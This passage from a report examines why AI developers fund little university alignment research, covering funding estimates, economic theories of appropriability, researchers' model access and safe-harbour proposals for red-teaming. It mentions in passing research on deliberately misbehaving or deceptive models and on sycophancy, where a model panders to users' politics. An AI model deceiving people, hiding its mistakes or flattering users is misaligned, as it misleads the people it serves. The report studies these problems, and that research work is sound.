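Definitions make an even bigger difference. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that academic funding contributes between $220,000 and $64 million a year to AI safety, excluding grants from philanthropists in the effective altruism movement. The range is so wide mainly because academics do a great deal of work on subjects such as robustness and transparency, which may or may not count as AI safety. McAleese settled on about $1 million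 in a normal year.

### What the AI Safety Index records

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a public comparison of companies. Its summer edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators, one of which covers support for outside safety research, including mentoring, grants, credits and access to models. Seven experts give each company a single grade for "existential safety", which covers this indicator and three others: the company's strategy, its monitoring of its own systems and its published research. Support for outside research therefore has no separate score.

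| Company | Grants and credits for outside safety research | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually $1,000 in credits per researcher | D+ |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project; up to $1,000 in credits per researcher | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | A research fund said to distribute $5–15 million a year | D |
| Meta | No dedicated grant programme identified | F |
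| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No dedicated grant programme identified | F |

The estimate leaves out the index's entry for a Google DeepMind fund because its only reference is a third-party website that lists grants. The fund is supposedly open to academics, postdoctoral researchers, independent researchers and nonprofits, for work on subjects such as interpretability and the alignment of the most advanced models. If half of its money went to universities, it would add $2.5 million to $7.5 million a year and might exceed everything else combined. Confirmation from Google, with a list of recipients, would be enough to change the conclusion about how little developers pay.

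The index also misses some support. It credits OpenAI but not Anthropic with contributing to the Alignment Project, although Anthropic was one of the project's first backers. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the other backers, are not among the nine companies it grades.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer mentoring through MATS, a programme that trains people to do alignment research, and Anthropic also runs a four-month fellowship with its own funding. Some participants may be doctoral students, but the money goes to individuals, so a professor cannot use it to run a laboratory.

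### Philanthropic money

Philanthropists give far more to AI safety than developers give to university alignment research. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and will probably make about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave $30 million. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million.

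Together that is about $535 million for 2025, with a little double counting because these funders sometimes support one another's projects. Their plans and recent giving suggest about $1.5 billion for 2026.

Funding has also grown fast. McAleese calculated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The 2025 figure is nearly nine times that, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of grant.

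Most of this money probably doesn't reach universities. McAleese gives five grants from 2023 as examples of Open Philanthropy's work, and the two largest went to nonprofits: $6.9 million to Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety. The funders do not publish how much goes to universities, and their totals include policy work, training programmes and other work that a university alignment laboratory would not do.

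But the share would have to be tiny for developers to have given more. If just 1% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants had gone to university alignment research, it would have given $4 million, compared with $2.5 million from developers and OpenAI's nonprofit. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, gave 27 AI safety grants in 2025 worth four times the central estimate of corporate funding for that year. Open Philanthropy's awards to two university groups, Percy Liang's at Stanford and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, total more than twice the central estimate for all corporate cash from 2023 to 2026. Those awards cover a longer period, but they show how much steady support for a university group costs.

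Governments have also contributed more than companies. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy provided $5 million. The remaining $15 million averages $7.5 million a year, three times the corporate figure for 2024. Not all of it was for alignment research at universities, because nonprofits could also apply and the programme covered robustness and the detection of unusual inputs as well as interpretability.

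### What developers spend on their own work

No developer publishes a budget for its own safety research. The usual figure is McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It covers DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the much smaller London company Conjecture.

McAleese did not have access to the companies' accounts and instead guessed the size of each safety team: 5 to 20 people at DeepMind, 5 to 20 at OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic and 5 to 15 at Conjecture. McAleese multiplied these by a median salary for each company, then roughly doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, travel and computing. The doubling is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. Multiplying the middle of each range by hand gives $30.5 million,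 so the headline figure fairly reflects its inputs.

The estimate is therefore roughly what the safety teams would cost if they worked at nonprofits. Developers probably spend more, as McAleese acknowledges, because their researchers use far more computing. The estimate is also old, putting Anthropic's entire staff at 164, and the industry is growing fast. A current estimate would have to be much larger, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing the size of today's teams or which employees count as safety researchers.

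Even this low figure is about 13 times the $2.5 million in corporate cash that reached university alignment groups in 2025. At McAleese's figure of $600,000 per employee at OpenAI or Anthropic, that would have paid for four company researchers. A professor would call $2.5 million a very large grant, which is partly why people at universities can easily miss the gap.

Developers give universities very little money compared with what they spend in total. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, a report on OpenAI's latest fundraising, puts the company's revenue at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. Its operating costs were therefore about $20.9 billion in three months, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares. At that rate, OpenAI spends $7.5 million, the size of its grant to the Alignment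 Project, in less than an hour.

The comparison is a little unfair, because those costs also include running ChatGPT, selling it and administering the company. But even if only a tenth of them went to research and development, OpenAI would be spending about $8.4 billion a year on it. The central estimate for 2026, $3.6 million from several companies combined, would be about 0.04% of that.

### Money for research on other subjects

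Developers have offered researchers in other fields much larger sums than they give universities for alignment, though often as credits and computing. A general reluctance to fund universities therefore doesn't explain why they give so little for alignment.

The largest pledge is the $2.4 billion of tools and credits that companies have promised to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. This is more than 600 times the central estimate for university alignment research in 2026. The two are barely comparable, though, because the companies valued the pledge at their own prices, government laboratories will use some of it, and a credit costs a company with spare computing capacity less than its face value. Anthropic's AI for Science programme also supports scientists with credits for its models.

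OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium is a better comparison because its founding partners are academic institutions. Its $50 million averages $3.3 million for each of the 15 partners OODA Loop reported, so a single partner could expect support worth about as much as all university alignment groups received from developers in 2026. Here too, only part of the total is cash.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and basic science, in a $15 million effort to help mathematicians study results produced by AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The foundation will spend the money on workshops and on evaluating the results, and will award some of it through an open call for proposals. The companies will also give tools and computing to researchers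 the foundation supports, including some outside mathematics, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026).

OpenAI made this pledge nine days after releasing a large collection of mathematical results from one of its unreleased models. Mathematicians who study those results will help show how valuable they are. The pledge is two-thirds the size of OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, so the Simons initiative is weak evidence that developers neglect alignment in particular. It is better evidence that they can pay academics quickly, through an independent body, when the subject is close to their own work.

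A smaller OpenAI programme covers the effects of AI on society. In August, OpenAI chose 14 projects at universities, research institutes and policy organisations in several countries, and promised them a combined $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. The cash averages about $71,000 per project for six months. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026), some of the projects will examine AI safety, but the one at Yonsei will use AI to analyse how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government.

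NVIDIA also put up $77 million, alongside $75 million from the National Science Foundation, for a set of open AI models for scientists, according to FedScoop's *NSF, NVIDIA partner to support development of open AI models for science*. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, leads the project, so universities benefit mostly as users.

The family foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has separately bought $108.3 million of computing from the cloud company CoreWeave to donate to universities and other nonprofit institutes, according to The Manila Times' *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave* (2026). This is a founder's gift rather than corporate funding, but NVIDIA itself plans to give some recipients free engineering help. The computing is for science and AI research in general, and some of it could support alignment research.

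The most telling comparison is with the OpenAI Foundation's $125 million for health data, because the same foundation also funds AI resilience. Mahajan and Trefethen justified the health data programme by pointing out that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. Much alignment research has the same problem, yet the foundation still hasn't named any recipients of its resilience grants.

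### Where money is scarce and where it no longer is

Cash from developers that a university alignment group can use to pay students and staff remains scarce compared with philanthropy, the developers' spending on their own safety teams and what the same companies offer other fields. It is also scarce compared with demand. At the Alignment Project's average award, the 41 shortlisted proposals that UK AISI did not fund would have cost around £18 million ($25 million), about seven times the central estimate for 2026. Reviewers may have found good reasons to reject some of them, but all 41 had already been chosen over roughly 700 other applications.

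The money is also unpredictable. OpenAI's nonprofit provided most of the corporate funding in 2024 and then nearly stopped, and the Alignment Project may not have a second round. A doctoral student needs about five years of support, so a professor could not safely have relied on either programme to hire one.

Money for AI safety as a whole is no longer as scarce as it was in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute had $6 million to grant and applicants seeking $105 million. A university group with a strong proposal can now apply to several philanthropic funders, and one in Britain may soon be able to get computing from NVIDIA that it could not have afforded. For a group held back by a lack of computing, corporate support would then have become plentiful very quickly.

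The OpenAI Foundation's position has changed even more. It began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. In 2024 it gave away more than a third of the cash it had at the start of the year, so it could not have funded universities on a much larger scale for long, but with its present stake in OpenAI it easily could. The Foundation expects to invest $1 billion in a year. If 1% of that went to university alignment research, the $10 million would exceed all the corporate cash in the central estimate for 2023 to 2026.

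## Why a company gains more from research it does itself

When a developer pays for research at a university, its rivals usually get the result too, because professors publish what they find. If the developer's own staff do the same work, the company can use the result before anyone else hears of it and employs the people who understand it best. Economists use the term "appropriability" for the share of a project's benefit that its funder can keep. The low appropriability of university research explains a good part of why developers spend so much more on their own safety teams than on alignment research at universities, though probably not all of it.

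### Why companies underinvest in research

The American economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research seldom produces anything a company can sell. It makes later inventions possible, but nobody can predict which ones, so the company that paid for the research may not be in the right business to use them. Nelson therefore expected companies with many kinds of product to do more basic research than specialised ones. According to *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), this view dominated economists' thinking about basic research for the next thirty years.

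Nelson also argued that society would gain from more research than companies choose to do. A company keeps adding research until the last dollar brings back only a dollar of profit. Other people also benefit from that last dollar, but the company has no reason to count their benefit. So the fact that developers find it worthwhile to run alignment teams suggests, if anything, that more alignment research would be worth paying for, not that enough is being done.

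In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson later judged that most of the argument had held up. The main exception was that companies and universities had been able to patent some basic research.

Kenneth Arrow gave the argument its standard form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He expected a market economy to underinvest in research because research is risky, because its funder can capture only part of the benefit, and because a finding costs the same to produce whether one company uses it or a hundred do. Selling the finding doesn't solve the problem, because a buyer cannot judge what it is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free.

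Arrow's example was a metal that turns out to resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the discovery. So does another researcher if the discovery leads them to test related metals, as do the people who use what that researcher finds. No patent system could make all of them pay. The problem is worst for research that is useful only in further research. A company earns a return on such research only if it can stop others from using the results. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't have to make a profit, would need to pay for much of it.

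Much alignment research is useful to people who didn't fund it. If a professor showed that a common way of training models also teaches them to hide their mistakes, every developer could change its training and other academics could look for related faults, all without paying the funder.

Risk is a weaker explanation for why today's AI developers fund little university research. Arrow pointed out that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, and a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue can easily afford a few failed university grants.

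### Four developers and one result

In a hypothetical case, four developers would each gain $3 million from research that costs $5 million. If a university did the work and published it, the four would gain $12 million between them, more than twice the cost. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $2 million, so none of them pays for it.

Now suppose one developer could do the same work in-house before the others learned of the result. The head start would bring it a further $4 million, perhaps because it could release a more reliable model a few months early. It would gain $7 million in total from work that costs $5 million, so it would go ahead.

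| What happens | Net gain to one developer |
|---|---|
| Someone else pays a university to do the work | $3 million |
| The developer does the work in-house | $2 million |
| All four share the cost of university work equally | $1.75 million |
| Nobody does the work | $0 |
| The developer pays a university alone | –$2 million |

Sharing the cost would leave every developer better off than if nobody did the work. But each would rather the other three paid, since it would then keep the whole $3 million. A developer that can do the work itself also gains slightly more by doing so than by sharing the cost.

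If the head start were worth less than $2 million, in-house work would lose money too, and nobody would do the research, even though it would be worth $12 million to the four companies combined. If all four expected a large head start and started at the same time, they could spend a total of $20 million to learn the same thing.

The example assumes that a developer loses nothing when its rivals benefit. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) model a company that loses profit as its rivals improve. The company adds research until the savings on its own inventions, minus that lost profit, equal the cost of the added research. In the example, if each of the three rivals' improvements cost the funder $1 million in lost sales, the losses would cancel its entire $3 million gain from the published result.

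Arora and colleagues tested the idea on about 800,000 scientific publications by American listed companies between 1980 and 2015. They counted a citation to a company's paper as internal use if it came from the company's own patents, and as a leak if it came from a rival's. Companies published more research when they used it themselves and less when their rivals used it. The stock market also valued research more when the company used it and less when rivals did. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

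A well-known example is Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com used discoveries that Xerox failed to turn into products. Xerox did profit from the laser printer, which was much closer to its main business. In the published version of *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) concluded that companies are likely to shift from research towards development as they become more sensitive to rivals using their science.

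Alignment could be a partial exception. A serious accident at one developer might lead to strict regulation of all developers or scare away their customers, so a developer could benefit when a rival makes its models safer. A developer has less to fear from sharing a finding the more it helps prevent such an accident and the less it helps make a better product.

### Research as a way to use other people's research

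Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company needs its own researchers to recognise valuable outside findings, understand them and adapt them to its products. They called this ability absorptive capacity, and said that companies acquire it largely as a by-product of doing research. This would explain why companies do any basic research, which is puzzling on Arrow's account because they could wait for others to publish.

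They tested this with data on 1,719 business units at 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977. Research managers had rated how relevant different sciences and outside sources were to progress in their industry. If absorptive capacity matters, companies should spend more on their own research when useful outside knowledge is hard to apply, as basic science usually is. Spending did rise with the relevance of basic sciences but not, on the whole, with that of applied sciences. It was also more strongly related to the importance of universities as a source of knowledge than to that of equipment suppliers, who tailor what they know to their customers' needs.

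In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies even spent more on research where findings leaked more easily, the opposite of what Arrow would predict. Cohen and Levinthal warned that this was not a direct test of their model, and the data come from American manufacturing half a century ago. Still, the mechanism applies well to alignment, a fast-moving field in which academics rarely write with one company's models in mind.

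Absorptive capacity gives a developer a good reason to employ alignment researchers, but a much weaker reason to fund universities. Once the company has a team that can use academic findings, it can use any that are published, no matter who paid for them. A grant helps only if the research would otherwise not happen, or would happen too late. But a developer with a strong team should get more out of such a grant than one without, so in-house and outside spending could grow together.

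### Companies' retreat from science

Companies haven't always preferred to do their own research. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi's *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018) covers more than 4,000 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006 and 452,297 scientific articles with at least one author on a company's staff. Among companies that published at all, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60%, while patents roughly doubled.

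Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut their output by about 25% a decade, and the decline was concentrated in influential journals. Investors came to value this work less. For a company with an established research programme, one more article was associated with about $900,000 of extra market value in the first decade and $295,000 in the second, while the value of patents did not fall. Acquirers also paid extra for a target's publications in the earlier years but almost nothing for them later.

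Science remained as useful to these companies as before. Their patents cited it more often, and the articles they cited were no older. Arora and colleagues concluded that companies probably gained less than before from doing research themselves, though they could not rule out rising costs or a greater reluctance to publish. Companies could increasingly buy inventions from universities and start-ups, and many had narrowed their range of products, which by Nelson's reasoning left them with fewer uses for an unexpected discovery.

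*The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, describes a division of labour that developed over three decades, as universities increasingly concentrated on research and large corporations on development. If AI followed that pattern, universities would do most alignment research and AI developers would turn it into products.

American companies in the 1920s and 1930s may be a better guide. Arora, Belenzon and Kosenko argued that these companies set up research laboratories because universities were too weak to meet their needs. The companies most likely to invest were large, close to the technological frontier and in industries with few competitors. Today's leading AI developers broadly fit this description, and they also have models and computing power that universities lack. If the parallel holds, a developer may do alignment research itself mainly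 because it doubts that a university could do the work, whether or not the results would leak.

### Which alignment research brings a return

Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, but proving that some future kind of system would remain safe does not help a company sell its models, at least for now. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considers whether each type of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful.

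| Type of research | Papers | Likely return to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful models, fewer embarrassing answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect: better understanding of models, easier hiring |
| Robustness | 10 | Models that customers can use in higher-stakes work |
| Safety by design, such as systems with mathematical guarantees | 2 | Little in the near term, and possibly less capable models |
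| Small models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | Little, with some risk to reputation and of liability |

Training models on human feedback is the clearest case. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so a developer can recover the cost from its customers. Even within this category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods they could use soon over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

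Research on models built to misbehave can have a negative return for a company. Showing how its training could produce a deceptive model may alarm the public and invite regulation. If something goes wrong later, a court may also be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew of the danger. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly argues that companies may avoid studying or publicising problems with products already on the market when those problems could hurt sales.

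Interpretability fits the theory less well, because it came second in the count although its commercial benefits are uncertain and indirect. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain this work better than its commercial incentives do. The count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished research, so it is better evidence of what companies chose to publish then than of what they work on now.

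A developer may underinvest even in safety work that improves its product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Each business's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data and *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. If *β* is ½, the developer needs four times as much data to halve the accident cost.

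The developer in the model pays for safety training before it negotiates fees with the businesses. The businesses keep part of what the training saves them, so the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants an advantage over its competitors. Tsoy limited the model to everyday errors such as toxic replies or bad advice. Catastrophic risks would probably make the developer's shortfall worse, since many of the people harmed would not be customers of any of these companies.

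When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project in February 2026, it described which alignment research it does itself and which it leaves to others. It keeps in-house the research that needs its most advanced models, and it also develops methods that can improve as fast as the models do. It wants much of this work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment", partly because releasing models in stages reveals problems early. The outside work includes subjects far from product development, such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science.

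This is close to the split the theory predicts. OpenAI keeps the work most likely to give it a head start, and mostly leaves to others the kind of work Arrow thought companies would neglect. Arrow also thought researchers should try many approaches early on, when nobody can tell which will succeed, and OpenAI likewise wants independent teams to test diverse assumptions.

OpenAI explained the split by who is better at the work, but that doesn't settle who should pay for it. A company can buy research from people who are better at it, just as it buys legal advice. Appropriability, meaning how much of the benefit a company can capture for itself, better explains why OpenAI's grant was modest.

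### Publication, reputation and liability

Developers publish much of their alignment research. The three companies in the count by Delaney and colleagues published more than two safety papers a month between them. A company can still benefit from doing the research in-house, because it can use the results before competitors see them and because publishing has its own benefits. A good interpretability paper, for instance, impresses researchers the developer wants to hire. If the developer had paid a university for the paper, those researchers would mostly be impressed with the university.

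Companies also choose what to publish from their own research. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private because it could help people attack the models. But developers publish too much for secrecy to be their main reason for preferring their own staff. Speed, expertise and credit probably matter more.

A company can also improve its reputation by funding outside research. OpenAI's grant brought it some good publicity, and the public may trust a safety finding more when it comes from a university. But a larger grant does not necessarily help a company's reputation more, because a developer that gives $1 million can announce its support for independent research in much the same words as one that gives $50 million.

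Liability should matter more, because it grows with the harm. In the four-developer example, suppose courts made developers pay for more of the damage their models cause, raising the value of the published result to each developer from $3 million to $6 million. Any one of them would then gain $1 million by paying for the research alone, even if its rivals used it for free. Regulation can have a similar effect. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a very strict one cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market. But a developer could respond to liability or regulation by hiring more staff, so universities would benefit only if they were the better or cheaper option.

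OpenAI may already have enough at stake to gain from paying the full cost of a university project, however much its rivals also benefit. Interfax-Ukraine reported that OpenAI's latest fundraising valued it at $1.25 trillion. If a $5 million project reduced the chance of an accident that ruined the company by one in 100,000, it would be worth $12.5 million to OpenAI's owners.

This makes it hard to explain the whole gap by appropriability, meaning how much of the benefit of research its funder can capture. Either developers doubt that a typical university project would reduce the risk by even that much, or they think the same money would achieve more in-house, or their managers give little weight to unlikely disasters. The theory of underinvestment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

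This argument also applies to all basic research, so by itself it can't explain why alignment would get less corporate funding than other subjects. It also doesn't predict that companies will fund almost no research. According to Arora and colleagues, American businesses paid for about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, or 43% of the national total. They also carried out about $86 billion of research themselves, some of it for other funders such as the government, but the similar totals suggest that most of the companies' money stayed in companies.

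Exploratory alignment research is unusual because it combines three problems for the company funding it. Its results are easy to share, many would be useful only with future systems, and some could embarrass the company. A drug company that funds basic biology has a better chance of getting a patent from the work.

### Whether philanthropy displaces company money

Philanthropists spend far more on AI safety than developers give universities for alignment, so developers may be holding back because they expect someone else to pay. In the four-developer example, a developer does best when another funder covers the $5 million. If a foundation regularly did so, a developer that might have joined a shared fund could keep its $1.25 million. It might even drop a planned in-house project, since it would gain $3 million from the foundation's project and only $2 million from its own.

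But a foundation can displace only money that a company would otherwise have spent. A grant for a mathematical theory of safe agents displaces nothing if no developer would have paid for that work. Displacement is more likely for research that developers need soon, such as better tests for models they are about to release.

The closest evidence comes from government funding. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) studied how American companies responded to university research. It used changes in federal research budgets that resulted from the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set them. These changes affected some companies more than others for reasons unrelated to the companies' own plans. Simply comparing public and corporate spending would have been misleading, because exciting new fields attract both.

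Arora and colleagues found that inventions from universities and public institutes reduced companies' demand for their own research, while advances in abstract knowledge had little or no effect. If alignment works the same way, philanthropic grants for theory displace very little corporate spending, while grants for ready-made tools might displace more. But the study measured companies' own research and development, and AI developers may decide whether to fund a professor for different reasons.

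The history of alignment funding gives little evidence that philanthropy displaced corporate money. Philanthropists had funded university alignment research for more than eight years before the main corporate programmes began. Corporate funding was higher in 2026 than in 2025, even though philanthropic funding also grew quickly. The AI boom could have raised both and hidden some displacement, but companies did not withdraw as philanthropists gave more.

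Philanthropists also look for subjects that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues wrote partly to help other funders avoid duplicating the companies' work. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated appeal from a philanthropic fund, lists alignment theory among the areas that industry neglects. In Britain, a government agency has put £59 million into AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, a subject on which the three companies had published almost nothing. If outside funders spend a lot on a subject and companies spend little, that may therefore mean only that the outside funders succeeded in finding a neglected subject.

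A convincing test of whether foundations displace developers' funding would need a change in philanthropic funding unrelated to developers' interest in the subject. For example, a foundation might have to cut its grants because its shares had collapsed in value. If developers then gave more to the subjects that had lost money than to similar subjects that had not, the foundation had probably been displacing their funding. Internal documents could also settle the question if they showed that a developer had turned down a professor because a foundation was likely to pay. Without such documents, researchers would need each developer's grants by subject and year, which the companies do not publish.

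## Access to models, computing power and confidential information

A developer's own researchers can examine the internals of its newest model and compare it with versions saved earlier in training. A professor with a grant usually can't do either, because developers don't sell that kind of access. Some alignment research is therefore worth less to a company when a university does it, even if the professor is as good as the company's staff. This explains only part of the funding gap, because theoretical work doesn't require access to a developer's models, and anyone can now download models only a few months behind the best.

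### What researchers need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into levels by what an outside auditor can do. With black-box access, the auditor can send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's parameters and activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its training data, code and internal test results. Researchers need the same kinds of access as auditors, though not always to the same model.

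Casper and colleagues gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. A researcher with black-box access can ask a model the same question twice, once as a conservative and once as a liberal. Different answers reveal a problem, but matching answers don't rule one out, because another question might have revealed it. With white-box access, the researcher can also train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence than matching answers that it won't pander to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

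Black-box access still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about how the actual system behaves. It also works with any model design and carries fewer security risks than deeper access.

If the researcher does find sycophancy and wants to know where it came from, they need to compare the model before and after the developer trained it on people's ratings. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists earlier versions among the things outside researchers need, along with the "base model", the version that exists before a developer turns it into an assistant. Training data would help show whether the sycophancy came from text or from the ratings. The researcher would also need usage records to find out how often the model is sycophantic towards real users.

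| What the research needs | What a university can usually get for a closed model | What the developer withholds, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Paid access to released models, sometimes with free credits | Unreleased models, for security and commercial reasons |
| Parameters and activations | Limited further training of some models, without seeing the parameters | The parameters themselves, since a thief could run or sell a copy |
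| Versions from during training | Very little | Most versions, since they reveal training methods and may lack safeguards |
| Training data | General descriptions | The data, because of trade secrets, privacy and copyright claims |
| Usage records | Published statistics, or conversations that volunteers agree to share | Individual conversations, because of users' privacy |
| Computing for repeated experiments | Small credits | Large allocations, which the developer can use itself or sell |

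Legal risk is an especially strong reason for developers to withhold training data. Casper and colleagues described how researchers examining widely used public datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. A similar discovery in a developer's private data could lead to lawsuits or a criminal investigation.

Computing power is different because a university can buy it if it has enough money, but alignment experiments often need a lot of it. A group comparing two training methods might train five models with each, to rule out luck, and repeat this at three model sizes, for a total of 30 training runs.

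### What the companies' access programmes offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give researchers credits. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. The terms for Google's cloud computing come from its *Application guidelines* and a listing by Granted AI, a directory of grants.

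| Programme | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | Publicly available models only; four reviews a year; credits expire after a year and can't move to a new university with the researcher |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 | Safety and alignment research only; standard models; monthly review; no explanation for rejected applicants |
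| Gemini Academic Program | Not published | Credits and higher usage limits; monthly review; Google can withdraw them at its discretion |
| Google Cloud research credits | Up to $5,000 for faculty and postdoctoral researchers; up to $1,000 a year for PhD students | Computing for research in any field; applicants submit a proposal and a cost estimate; decision in six to eight weeks |

These are small amounts. OpenAI's student fellowships in 2024 included $75,000 for computing and other research costs, 75 times the most a researcher can get in credits from its access programme. Anthropic has also offered academics more than $1,000. UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) advertised credits of up to $20,000 for scientists. Even so, Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications for its safety and alignment credits in a week.

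The credits also don't suit some of the research they are meant to support. OpenAI lists interpretability as an area of interest, including how models work mechanistically. But *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that interpretability research often requires a model's parameters, which OpenAI's credits don't provide.

Developers sometimes give outsiders more access. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to models it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited them to safety research and allowed the company to review their prompts and the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company first gave researchers access in 2022, before Claude was on sale, but only "in select cases". Anthropic now reserves unreleased models for a very limited number of testing partnerships, which are separate from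 its credit programme.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Even researchers who pay for queries can lose access to a model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the testing that safety researchers do. To see whether a model will produce something harmful, a researcher has to ask for it, and the company may treat the request as misuse. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other projects.

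Researchers also faced some risk of a lawsuit. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues thought such risks led some researchers to choose safer topics or share their findings only with close contacts. They based this on informal conversations with colleagues, and acknowledged that these left out anyone who had been deterred from doing the research at all.

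They proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal "safe harbour", a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting problems. Those rules would require researchers to protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually give the company up to 90 days before publishing the details. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and would offer a fair appeal if it did. The company would not be the only one to decide whether researchers had acted in good faith.

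Longpre and colleagues also wanted companies to let universities or other trusted bodies decide which researchers get access. A university would authorise its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta already had a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Some universities have also distributed AI credits. *After the Award* (2026), a survey of access programmes, includes a University of Toronto award of Claude credits and Stanford grants of Google Cloud credits.

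OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. OpenAI still requires researchers in its access programme to follow its ordinary usage policies, and tells anyone suspended by mistake to appeal. Anthropic's programme gives no exemption either, but a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek one. Others who want to test the model's safeguards can apply to the company's bug bounty programme. This bears out a complaint in the 2024 paper that access often depends on knowing someone at the company.

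A safe harbour would cost a developer much less than a large grant programme. It would also let professors use other funders' grants for work they now avoid.

### Safer ways to give deeper access

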